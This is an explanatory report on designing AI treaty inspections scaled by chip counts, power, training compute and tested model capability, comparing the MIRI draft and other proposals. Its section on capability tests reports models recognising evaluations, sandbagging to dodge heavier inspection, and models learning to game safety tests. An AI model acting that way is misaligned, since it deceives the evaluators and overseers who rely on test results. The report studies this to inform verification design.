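# Designing AI treaty inspections whose intensity follows compute capacity and model capability

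## What AI inspections would check and why their intensity could vary

An AI inspection regime would let states check that others respect agreed limits on the most powerful AI systems, much as nuclear inspectors check that reactor fuel is not used in weapons. As of December 2026, no international AI agreement with inspections is in force. The ideas come from draft treaties and technical studies, most of them written since 2023. These usually refer to verification, which is broader than inspection. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) define a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. This includes both satellite monitoring and on-site inspections. Scher and Thiergart expect on-site inspections to matter a good deal, because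 much of the ideal technology does not exist yet and physical access to data centers can often substitute for it.

The usual argument for verification, given by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, is that a state may refuse limits it cannot check, because limiting its own AI while a rival carries on could put it at a strategic disadvantage. Whether the checks would work is less settled. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concluded that states could verify rules on data-center AI within a few years, given serious effort. Opinion is much more divided on verification devices built into the hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to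 impossible.

### From a chip to a training run

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer works through enormous amounts of data and keeps adjusting these numbers until the model performs well. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference. Both training and inference need AI chips, which are processors that carry out many multiplications at once. A server often holds eight chips, and a cluster is a group of servers wired together so that all their chips can share one task. A data center is a building that houses one or more clusters, along with their power supply and cooling. A training run is a single job on a cluster. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, that job uses thousands of chips for months, and Baker and colleagues noted that developers were already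 approaching hundreds of thousands in early 2025.

Floating-point operations (FLOP) are arithmetic steps, and their total number measures the size of a training run. FLOP/s measures how many of those steps hardware performs per second. Because chips differ in speed, drafters convert their capacity into H100-equivalents, a unit named after a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ (a million billion) operations a second at 16-bit precision, that is, on numbers sixteen binary digits long. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the unit at 990 trillion operations a second, so a chip twice that fast counts as two H100-equivalents.

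An H100 in use, with its share of the server, draws about 1 kilowatt before cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, therefore treat a 10-megawatt site as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The power needed per H100-equivalent falls as newer chips do more work per watt. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a world total of 15 million H100-equivalents drawing over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts each.

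A cluster of 10,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40 percent of its rated speed would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP (10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds). Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Sixteen H100s would need more than 150 years to match the 90-day run. Treaty drafters rely heavily on this arithmetic, because anyone who knows how many chips a country has, and how they connect, knows roughly the largest training run it could finish in a year. A limit on unmonitored hardware therefore also limits how large a secret training run can be.

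Chips in separate buildings can work on one task over a fast enough link, which makes it harder to decide which chips count as one cluster. Scher and colleagues treat chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they perform a task together. Baker and colleagues go by who controls the chips, so hardware scattered over many locations still counts as one cluster if it has a single controller. Under either definition, a company could not escape the rules simply by splitting its cluster among ten warehouses.

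### What inspectors would try to establish

Inspection normally starts from a declaration, in which a state reports its clusters or its planned training runs. The declaration is correct if everything in it is true, as when a state reports 20,000 chips in a hall and inspectors count 20,000. It is complete if it leaves nothing out, so a correct declaration is still incomplete if the state has a second hall across the country that it did not report.

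Baker and colleagues divide the work along similar lines, starting from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. For declared activity, they want proof that models and their outputs were produced as the developer claims, and that the models have the properties the rules require. For undeclared activity, they want to confirm that known data centers did no unreported work and that there are no hidden data centers. A declared data center can therefore fail on completeness even if all 20,000 of its chips are in place, for example if a quarter of them spent two months on an unreported job.

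According to the same study, a state that wants to cheat will pick the route on which it is least likely to get caught, so the whole regime is roughly as strong as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues add that a state could also cheat by combining small violations of several kinds. By this reasoning, which applies to any graded design, adding inspectors at a large declared site does nothing to stop a state whose forbidden cluster is somewhere else.

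Inspections can be routine or prompted by suspicion. Routine inspections follow a standing schedule or selection rule and don't imply wrongdoing. For example, inspectors might visit every declared site above a certain size each quarter. A state requests a challenge inspection when it suspects a violation, for example after a satellite picture shows heavy new cooling equipment on an undeclared warehouse in another state. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives each member the right to request such an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and drafters of AI agreements have borrowed the idea. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for AI agreements and found challenge inspections in six.

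States also monitor each other without the other side's cooperation, using their own satellites, signals interception and other sensors, which arms control calls national technical means. The satellite that photographed the warehouse is an example. Belfield recalls that Soviet objections to on-site inspection had been an obstacle to Cold War arms control, and that when agreements came in the early 1970s, the two sides relied on satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering. These methods would be less useful for AI, because finding a data center by satellite reveals little about what the chips inside are computing.

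The terms used in nuclear inspections apply to AI better than the detection tools do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that border guards can detect nuclear material because it is radioactive, whereas AI chips emit no radiation that would reveal them. The IAEA also works only with the consent of the states it inspects, and an AI inspectorate would face the same constraint.

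### Sorting states by status or by what they possess

A treaty has to specify who receives inspectors. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, this depends on a state's legal status. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are the five members that qualify. Every other member must accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The five have no such duty under the treaty, though they have since volunteered some civilian sites.

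Nothing a country does later can change its class. India, which tested its first device in 1974, could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The compulsory inspections also fall entirely on the countries without recognized arsenals, and critics have long objected to this. Belfield, who proposes an AI counterpart to the NPT, expects it to meet the same complaint, that it draws an unfair line between states that may have a dangerous capability and states that may not. (Even the nuclear system bends a little toward capacity: the IAEA has a lighter standard protocol for states with only small quantities of nuclear material.)

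The alternative is to set the intensity of inspections by what each country possesses. A country with 200,000 H100-equivalents in one hall would face heavy inspection, while a country with a few university clusters would only fill in a form. If the second country built a large data center, it would face heavier inspection, regardless of its alliances or treaty class. The EU's AI Act and the 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, took a similar approach to companies by attaching extra duties to models trained above a set amount of computation. Belfield defends that approach partly on the grounds that an organization that can afford a frontier training run can also afford the scrutiny, which would add only a small fraction to its expenses.

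Computing hardware is an attractive target for AI inspections because inspectors can count it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that frontier AI needs huge computing resources, that these take up physical space in large clusters, and that chips, unlike data and algorithms, cannot be copied. A few owners also hold most of the chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. According to its running collection *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The heaviest inspections would therefore concern few owners and, for now, few countries.

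But a list of those countries would quickly go out of date. World AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that pace, a country that held a tenth of the total and bought nothing would hold about 3 percent a year later. Epoch AI found that Germany, Japan and France, traditional leaders in supercomputing, had only marginal roles in AI clusters by May 2025. An NPT-style cutoff date set in the supercomputing era could have left them in the top class permanently. The evidence of rapid change is weaker at the very top. The United States had about three-quarters of cluster performance in Epoch AI's count, and the later estimate of 72 percent, made by a different method, does not suggest that another country is about to overtake it. The size of every country's holdings has changed, as has the order of the countries further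 down.

If the inspection burden depends on how many chips a state declares, a state can lighten it by hiding chips. Sorting states by status avoids this problem, because no state can conceal whether it exploded a nuclear bomb before 1967. The number of hidden chips could be large. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of the country's total. The smugglers were evading American export controls rather than a treaty, and the wide range reflects poor data, but even the low figure would fill a very large data center. A capacity rule therefore needs some way of checking states that declare few or no chips. Otherwise, the states that hide chips most successfully would face the lightest inspections.

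### Five levels of inspection

To compare proposals it helps to have a common scale. The one used here is an ordering of measures found in several proposals, from light to heavy, and no treaty draft contains it in this form:

1. Declaration only.
2. Declaration checked from a distance, for example by satellite.
3. Periodic visits.
4. Continuous instruments on site.
5. Resident inspectors who approve training runs.

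Each level includes the ones before it, and one country may have sites at several levels. Challenge inspections are separate from these levels because they can take place at any site, even in a country that normally only files declarations.

Of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's tables, seven include a registry of chip locations, seven include on-site inspectors, and six include satellite surveillance. Five include tamper-proof cameras, and four include prior approval of training runs. Support does seem to decline as the measures become more intrusive. However, several of the proposals share authors, so they are not eight independent opinions, and Koopmanschap and Barten chose proposals that went into detail about enforcement.

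### The MIRI draft

The fullest draft text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers think that AI developers are not on course to keep superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, under control. Under the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, states would halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, while existing AI services kept running. The parties would ban training runs above a set size, supervise smaller runs within a set range, register their computing clusters and accept continuous monitoring of them. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its only initial members, would govern the agreement, and a technical body under a director-general would coordinate the inspections. Either country could veto the technical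 body's decisions, and each would run its own verification effort with full access to the data. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and they propose building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

The draft sorts states by capacity for monitoring and by status for authority. Any cluster above the size limit is monitored, whichever member country it is in, and former frontier training sites might need closer monitoring than others. Authority depends on status because the draft gives it to the United States and China by name. This matters most for challenge inspections, which require consensus in the Council. As the article is written, either country could block an inspection on its own territory, and the other would have to rely on its intelligence services instead.

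## Choosing the measure: chips, power, training compute or model capability

The MIRI draft decides which sites to monitor by counting their chips, and which training runs to ban or supervise by counting their FLOP. Drafters could also go by the power a data center draws, or by how well a finished model does on tests. These four quantities come from different people and become known at different points in a model's development:

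| Measure | Who reports it | How an inspector checks it | When it becomes known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips, in H100-equivalents | The owner, through its government | Counts chips on site and compares the total with supply records | Before training |
| Data-center power and footprint | The operator or its electricity supplier | Reads meters, or estimates from satellite pictures | Before training, often during construction |
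| FLOP per training run | The developer | Compares records of what the chips did with the hours they had available | As a plan before training, as a true figure at the end |
| Tested capability | The developer or an outside tester | Runs the tests, after confirming that it has the right model | After training, or partway through on unfinished versions |

### Chips and power

Chips are the easiest of the four to check with today's tools. Scher and Thiergart describe visits in which inspectors count the chips in a data center and then install cameras so that no declared chip can be removed unnoticed. They also describe a remote version, in which a chip responds to signals from servers in known places and the delay shows roughly how far away it is. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret cryptographic key could fake its responses, so the remote version would probably need chips with better protection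 against tampering.

A chip count measures what a country could do with its hardware. Twenty thousand chips that answer customers' questions count the same as twenty thousand that are training a frontier model. The H100-equivalent also reflects only arithmetic speed, although memory and the links between chips affect what a cluster can train. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests that a treaty might also have to cap the memory of unmonitored clusters if developers learn to spread one training run across many small sites. (Barnett is also a co-author of the MIRI draft.)

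Power's advantage over the other three measures is that a rival can estimate it without help from the country concerned. Harack and colleagues expect states to learn roughly what each other is investing in computing and electricity in this way. But power is an imprecise measure of computing capacity. Depending on the age of its chips, a 100-megawatt data center might hold 100,000 H100-equivalents or over 140,000, so an owner could add a lot of capacity by replacing old chips, without drawing more power. A large data center that only hosts websites and email would also get the same inspection level as an AI cluster of the same wattage.

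Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to looking for data centers, partly because hidden data centers may be hard to find and partly because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch. Chip counts also seem the right basis for setting inspection levels. Power is more useful as a check on those counts. If an owner declares 20,000 H100-equivalents, which need about 20 megawatts, at a site that draws 200, inspectors should ask what uses the rest.

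### Why the MIRI draft limits training compute

The FLOP used in a training run is closer to what a treaty would be trying to control, because it measures what a developer did and not only what it could do. It is also harder to check. Scher and Thiergart propose that the data center keep a register of what its chips did. Inspectors would confirm parts of the register by rerunning some of the jobs, and the operator would then show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. The jobs would have to be rerun in a data center that both sides trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order.

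Small gaps in accounting for chip-hours matter. A hall of 10,000 H100s provides 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. Suppose inspectors can account for 20 million of them. At 40 percent of rated speed, the missing 1.6 million would be enough for about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a little over a tenth of GPT-4's training compute but more than half of DeepSeek-R1's, and Scher and colleagues counted DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, as near the frontier in late 2025.

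The MIRI draft uses compute, measured in FLOP, as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities, and would have little reason to do so if it could limit those capabilities directly. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that ideal coordination might restrict dangerous development itself, perhaps by requiring international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. They used compute as a proxy because they thought AI safety was too poorly understood for anything better.

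The draft by Scher and colleagues gives a more specific reason, which is that the field cannot reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities and nobody knows what scale of training would produce them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise lists, among the limitations of the company's own assessment, that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. A treaty could still forbid models above some level of ability, but neither a developer nor an inspector could know beforehand whether a planned training run would break the rule.

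A test can show that a model has crossed a capability limit only after the model exists. Barnett explains that this is a problem because a single cluster of only a few chips can run a frontier model, even if training it took many thousands. The parameters of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive, and it may be impossible to prove to another government that every copy has been deleted. A limit on compute can take effect earlier, because inspectors can stop a training run before it finishes.

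This is a strong argument for writing the ban in terms of compute, but a weaker one for tying the inspection level to compute alone. If an inspectorate learns in March that a country has an unexpectedly capable model, it can send more inspectors in April without anyone having to undo the training.

### Where compute misleads

A training run's FLOP total leaves out the computation used to run the model afterwards. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, do better when they run for longer, so a developer can improve results without further training. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft depends on training remaining the main route to better AI, and they see early signs that this is changing. But Barnett argues that if dangerous results require a great deal of computation at this stage, only large clusters can produce them, and a treaty would probably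 be monitoring those already. Extra running time is therefore a much bigger problem for a rule based on FLOP per training run than for one based on installed chips.

Developers first train a model on a very large body of general data (pre-training), then adjust it with smaller sets of examples or practice on particular tasks (post-training). This makes it hard to decide what counts as a training run. If only pre-training counts, a developer can do as much post-training as it likes. If each job counts separately, a developer can start with a model that someone else trained and report only its own small addition. Counting all the computation in a model's history prevents both, but it requires records from whoever did the earlier work, possibly in a country outside the treaty. Scher and Thiergart dealt mainly with pre-training and accepted that future agreements may need to focus on post-training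 or on running models.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by at least threefold a year, according to estimates that Barnett collects. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of what the older GPT-4 took. The requirement can also fall suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold on its own. A steady decline would give treaty members some warning that their limits were out of date, but a sudden drop of that size might not.

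For this reason, the MIRI draft also proposes banning some research. Inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods in the medium-sized training runs the draft permits. Harack and colleagues are less worried about the long run because, they argue, AI has to run on some hardware however the methods change. That is true, but the hardware also has to be scarce enough to monitor. Barnett thinks that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

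Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters (weights) anyone can download. A country that downloads one has done no training and needs very few chips to use it, so inspectors could not tell what it has from its chip count or FLOP total.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. For instance, the stronger model solves a set of difficult problems, and the weaker model learns from the written solutions. The company that made the stronger model has paid for most of the computation, and none of that computation appears in the second developer's accounts.

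Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents on using US models to train Chinese ones (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, November 2026). Such projects can be small. In one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-72B.

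Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, a generous guess, one pass through all of them would take 6 × 72 billion parameters × 54 million tokens, or about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A single H100 could do that in less than a day. The MIRI draft requires no approval for runs below the lower of its two limits, which is about 400 times this amount.

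Sources disagree about how much distillation explains China's progress. A US official familiar with talks between the two governments in Chengdu in July told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none offered a measurement. The American and Chinese sides each have an obvious interest in their version.

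Drafters don't need to settle the argument, because a compute rule has a problem even if the Chinese account is right. If distillation is only one of several factors, some of the others, especially algorithms and model design, also let a developer get more from the same number of chips. On either account, a country can be closer to the frontier than inspectors would expect from its hardware.

Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do and does not remove the need for advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily would leave developers waiting for breakthroughs elsewhere. Compute is probably still a decent guide to which countries will reach a new capability first, but it is much less reliable for judging which are close behind.

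### Where capability tests mislead

Testing models directly would avoid all of these problems, because a test measures a model's abilities regardless of how it got them. But inspectors would need access to the model, and developers do not release everything they build. Anthropic said in its published account of Claude Mythos Preview that it had withheld the model from general release because of a large increase in capabilities. Instead, a limited set of partners used it for defensive cybersecurity work, so an inspectorate that tested only products on sale would have missed it.

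Governments that want earlier access currently have to ask. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), drawing on Financial Times reporting, reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examine Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. AISI did test the next version, Mythos 5.2. Because a treaty could hardly rely on the developer's goodwill, it would have to require developers to declare every model above some size or test score, released or not, and include a right to test those models.

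Inspectors would then have to make sure they were testing the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests inside a sealed area of the chip, where only code that both sides have approved can run, and confirming that the weights there match the ones in everyday use. They doubt that existing chips would be secure enough against a determined government. A model may also be modified after it passes. Barnett counts a system as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to become so, so testers would have to try improving the model as well as testing it unmodified.

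The model may also recognize that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) presents new results on this. According to a Chinese news report on them, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an evaluation. These were alignment evaluations, which look at how a model chooses to behave, for example whether it deceives its users when it has a chance to.

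The 96 percent figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, which is weaker than concluding that it was. If the model wondered about this just as often in ordinary use, the figure would not show that it could tell the two apart. The figure also doesn't show how the suspicion changed the model's behavior. Most importantly for a treaty, suspicion affects alignment evaluations and capability tests differently. It spoils an alignment evaluation if it causes the model to behave well, but a model that suspects a difficult chemistry question is a test still has to know the answer.

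A model that can tell when it is being tested could deliberately do badly on tests and well everywhere else, either because of its own goals or because its developer trained it to. Researchers call this sandbagging. Companies usually have no reason to want it, because high scores help sell their products. But if a treaty assigned more inspectors to models with high scores, both the company and its government would have a reason to want sandbagging.

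There is some evidence that recognizing a test already affects what models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses an audit in which Anthropic examined its models' internal activity. Mythos 5.2 seemed to treat the situation as a test, and to let that influence a real choice, in 43 percent of its transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of this influence. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to near American levels in a few months.

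A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. A high score is much better evidence that it has one, because a model can hide what it can do more easily than it can fake what it can't. (It could have memorized the answers, but testers can write new questions.)

### Two countries and a combined rule

In a hypothetical example, Country A has 500 H100-equivalents. Its engineers downloaded an open-weight model and trained it for ten days on the outputs of a stronger one. The resulting model is close to the frontier and better than any model available for download. Country B has 200,000 H100-equivalents, some in foreign-owned data centers, and uses them all to run older models for paying customers. In this example, a low reading on the chosen measure puts a country at level 1, where it only files declarations, and a high reading puts it at level 4, where monitoring instruments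 run continuously on site.

| Measure | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | Level 1 (500) | Level 4 (200,000) |
| Power, before cooling | Level 1 (about 0.5 megawatts) | Level 4 (about 200 megawatts) |
| FLOP in largest training run | Level 1 (about 1.7 × 10²³) | Level 1 (no training) |
| Tested capability | Level 4 (near the frontier) | Level 1 (older models only) |

Training compute is the worst measure here because it puts both countries at the lowest level. A's ten days of work used about 4 percent of the computation that went into DeepSeek-R1. B has trained nothing, but if it used its chips for training for 90 days at 40 percent of their rated speed, it could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about thirty times the compute used for GPT-4. At Level 1, nobody would be on site to notice the change. Using capability alone has the same defect for B, because the first worrying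 test result would arrive after the training run had finished.

The simplest fix is to give each country the higher of two inspection levels, one based on its chips and the other on its models' capability test results. A and B would then both be at level 4, for different reasons. A low test score would never reduce the level set by the chips, because otherwise a government with a large cluster could get lighter inspections by training its models to fail. The treaty could still require developers to submit any model trained with more than a certain amount of FLOP for testing, and inspectors could use power readings to detect false chip counts.

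B might fairly complain that it faces continuous monitoring for running a chatbot service. It could ask for a lower level if it made large training runs physically impractical. Scher and Thiergart describe one way to do this, in which chips have fast links within groups of, say, 128 but very slow links to anything outside. The slow links are enough for answering questions in text but far too slow for training a large model across many groups. Inspectors would still need to visit often enough to check that nobody had rewired the hall.

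The trigger for A should apply only when a country's developers produce a model more capable than any already available for download, as A's engineers did. If it applied to any country that possessed a near-frontier model, a single open release could move every country with a few servers to level 4 overnight, and no inspectorate could cope with that.

Even then, the higher level would accomplish less in A than in B. Instruments on A's 500 chips could show whether its engineers were training the model further, but could not rule out that a copy had left the building. The rule also depends on someone finding out about the model. If A sells access to it online, any other member of the treaty can sign up and test it. If A keeps the model secret and uses it only within its government, a truthful declaration of 500 chips would not reveal it, and A would stay at level 1.

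## Setting the declaration threshold and revising it

Country A would have to declare its 500 chips only if the treaty set its declaration threshold below 500. Drafters can derive a threshold from the training run they most want to prevent. They decide how large a run they could tolerate in a building nobody has declared, and how long a cheat might be willing to wait for the result. One formula then gives the number of chips:

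Time to finish a run = FLOP in the run ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that it reaches in practice. This fraction is usually well below 1, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

### How MIRI arrived at 16 chips

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller runs. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared and monitored facility. To connect the two rules, Scher and colleagues assumed that someone cheating would train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and would get half the rated speed. Sixteen H100s would then perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second (16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5). At that rate, they would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in about two years.

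So an undeclared cluster could easily complete a run that needed approval. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained at that scale have so far appeared harmless. They set their threshold to make banned runs impractical.

The two-year figure depends heavily on the assumed numerical precision and utilization. At 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, the same chips would need five years. Training with 4-bit numbers, which newer chips support, could cut the time to about one year for a cluster with the same number of H100-equivalents.

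A two-year run would be unprecedented, as MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* points out, and someone might discover it before it finished. It might also produce a worse model than a shorter run would. A developer who needs a model by a fixed date can start early with old methods or late with better ones. If progress makes each chip-hour more valuable at a continuous rate g, the value of a run of T years is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses this rule, with g combining the growth of hardware price-performance, algorithmic efficiency and spending. For the slow progress expected under a MIRI-style halt, the best run length is about two years. If algorithms alone improved threefold a year, it would be eleven months.

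The 16-chip threshold fits the draft's post-training limit much less well. To stop developers from greatly improving existing models, the draft bans post-training them with more than 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen H100s reach that in 73 days. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. A cheat could therefore download one and break the limit without ever owning enough chips to declare. The threshold would have to be one or two chips for breaking this limit to take two years as well.

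A limit on memory might narrow this gap. The November 2025 text measures clusters by speed and treats memory as less important, and Scher and colleagues kept the 16-chip line in their 2026 conference version. But Parshall, writing in November 2026, describes the draft as also limiting unregistered clusters to 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips), which is as much as sixteen standard H100s hold. Ordinary training methods need roughly 16 bytes per parameter, so this would be enough to train a model of about 80 billion parameters, while the largest open models have around a trillion. Methods that adjust only a small part of a model need much less memory, so the limit would probably slow cheating but not prevent it.

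Parshall notes that checks at the point of sale can't enforce the draft's 25-gigabit limit on links between machines, because the buyer can rewire the machines later.

### Choosing the banned run

All these calculations assume 10²⁴ FLOP, the least certain number in the draft. MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI that does not substantially increase the risk of catastrophe. A limit that is too low wastes a great deal of value, and one that is too high could be disastrous.

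Scaling laws predict from small experiments how a larger model's error will fall as its training compute grows, but MIRI gives two reasons why they can't show where the danger begins. The error measures how well a model predicts text, and someone would have to connect it to abilities that matter in the real world. The laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same, when both are improving quickly. MIRI calls its choice a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins. It also has to bet that any illegal research done afterwards won't make 10²² FLOP enough to train it.

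Given that uncertainty, MIRI set the ban below the compute used for near-frontier models of the time, at a level that costs around a million dollars to reach. As a precedent for setting limits below what states already have, Scher and colleagues mention the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Its negotiators, however, had a clearer idea of what a battleship could do than negotiators would have of an AI model's capabilities.

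Other drafters chose very different thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that only four specify any. Besides the MIRI draft, these are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025. In the table, a regulated activity is one that needs monitoring (in the MIRI draft) or a license (in Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals).

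| Proposal | Banned run (FLOP) | Regulated run (FLOP) | Banned hardware (FLOP/s) | Regulated hardware (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²⁴; 10²³ for post-training | 10²² | Not given | 16 H100s, about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ |

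Miotti and colleagues would also require a license for modifications that make a model more capable, whatever their size in FLOP.

A chip threshold is hard to assess without the FLOP limit it protects. If the hardware figures refer to 16-bit operations, Miotti's lower threshold is about 100 H100s and Aguirre's is about 1,000. Running at half speed, the largest unlicensed cluster under Miotti's proposal would need more than six years to complete a run that required a license and more than 600 years to complete a banned one. Under Aguirre's proposal, the licensed run would take less than eight months and the banned run 63 years. MIRI's proposal permits the smallest undeclared cluster of the three, but that cluster could complete a banned run soonest because the ban starts at a FLOP limit a thousand times lower.

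Existing laws also use compute thresholds, but mainly to pick out developers. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the first working example was the now-revoked 2023 US executive order, which required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, both set the threshold at 10²⁶. Unlike the order, none of these three laws requires owners to declare a cluster because of its size.

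MIRI's ban would therefore start at a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American ones. The comparison is a little unfair because the laws impose safety and reporting duties on large models, while the MIRI draft would forbid such models. But the draft's supporters would still have to persuade governments to ban training runs that are too small to count as frontier development under these laws.

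### The costs of a low threshold and a high one

The formula shows how much a higher declaration threshold would give away. The table uses MIRI's assumptions of 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization, and supposes that a cheat owns a single cluster just below the threshold:

| Threshold in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Largest run in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 5 × 10²³ FLOP |
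| 64 | 6 months | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

With a threshold of 1,000, one undeclared site could exceed GPT-4's training compute within a year. A cheater with several sites might do more, if the sites could share the work.

A low threshold greatly increases the number of sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts (enough power for about 10,000 H100-equivalents) and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts (enough for about 100). These counts are old and cover all kinds of data centers, so the number with AI chips to declare would differ. At a threshold of 16 chips, the sites to check would also include laboratories and office server rooms, and Scher and colleagues concede that clusters below about 100 chips may be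 quite difficult to find.

Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, more than almost all hobbyists could afford. But a university department or small company could exceed that threshold by buying a single server, since Parshall counts one with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips as about 18 H100-equivalents. If the computing capacity a dollar buys continues to grow by 37 percent each year, the current rate in Parshall's calculations, capacity that cost $500,000 in mid-2025 would cost less than $200,000 by mid-2028. A fixed threshold would therefore gradually cover smaller buyers.

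How much this matters depends on what the treaty requires of those buyers. Under the MIRI draft, the department would have to keep its server in a declared facility with continuous monitoring, possibly by moving it to someone else's data center and using it remotely. In a graded regime, the same server could be at level 1, where the department only files a declaration, and visits could begin at a much larger size. That makes a threshold of 16 far easier to defend. Someone could still use a declared but unmonitored server to break the post-training limit, though inspectors would at least know where it was and whom to ask about it.

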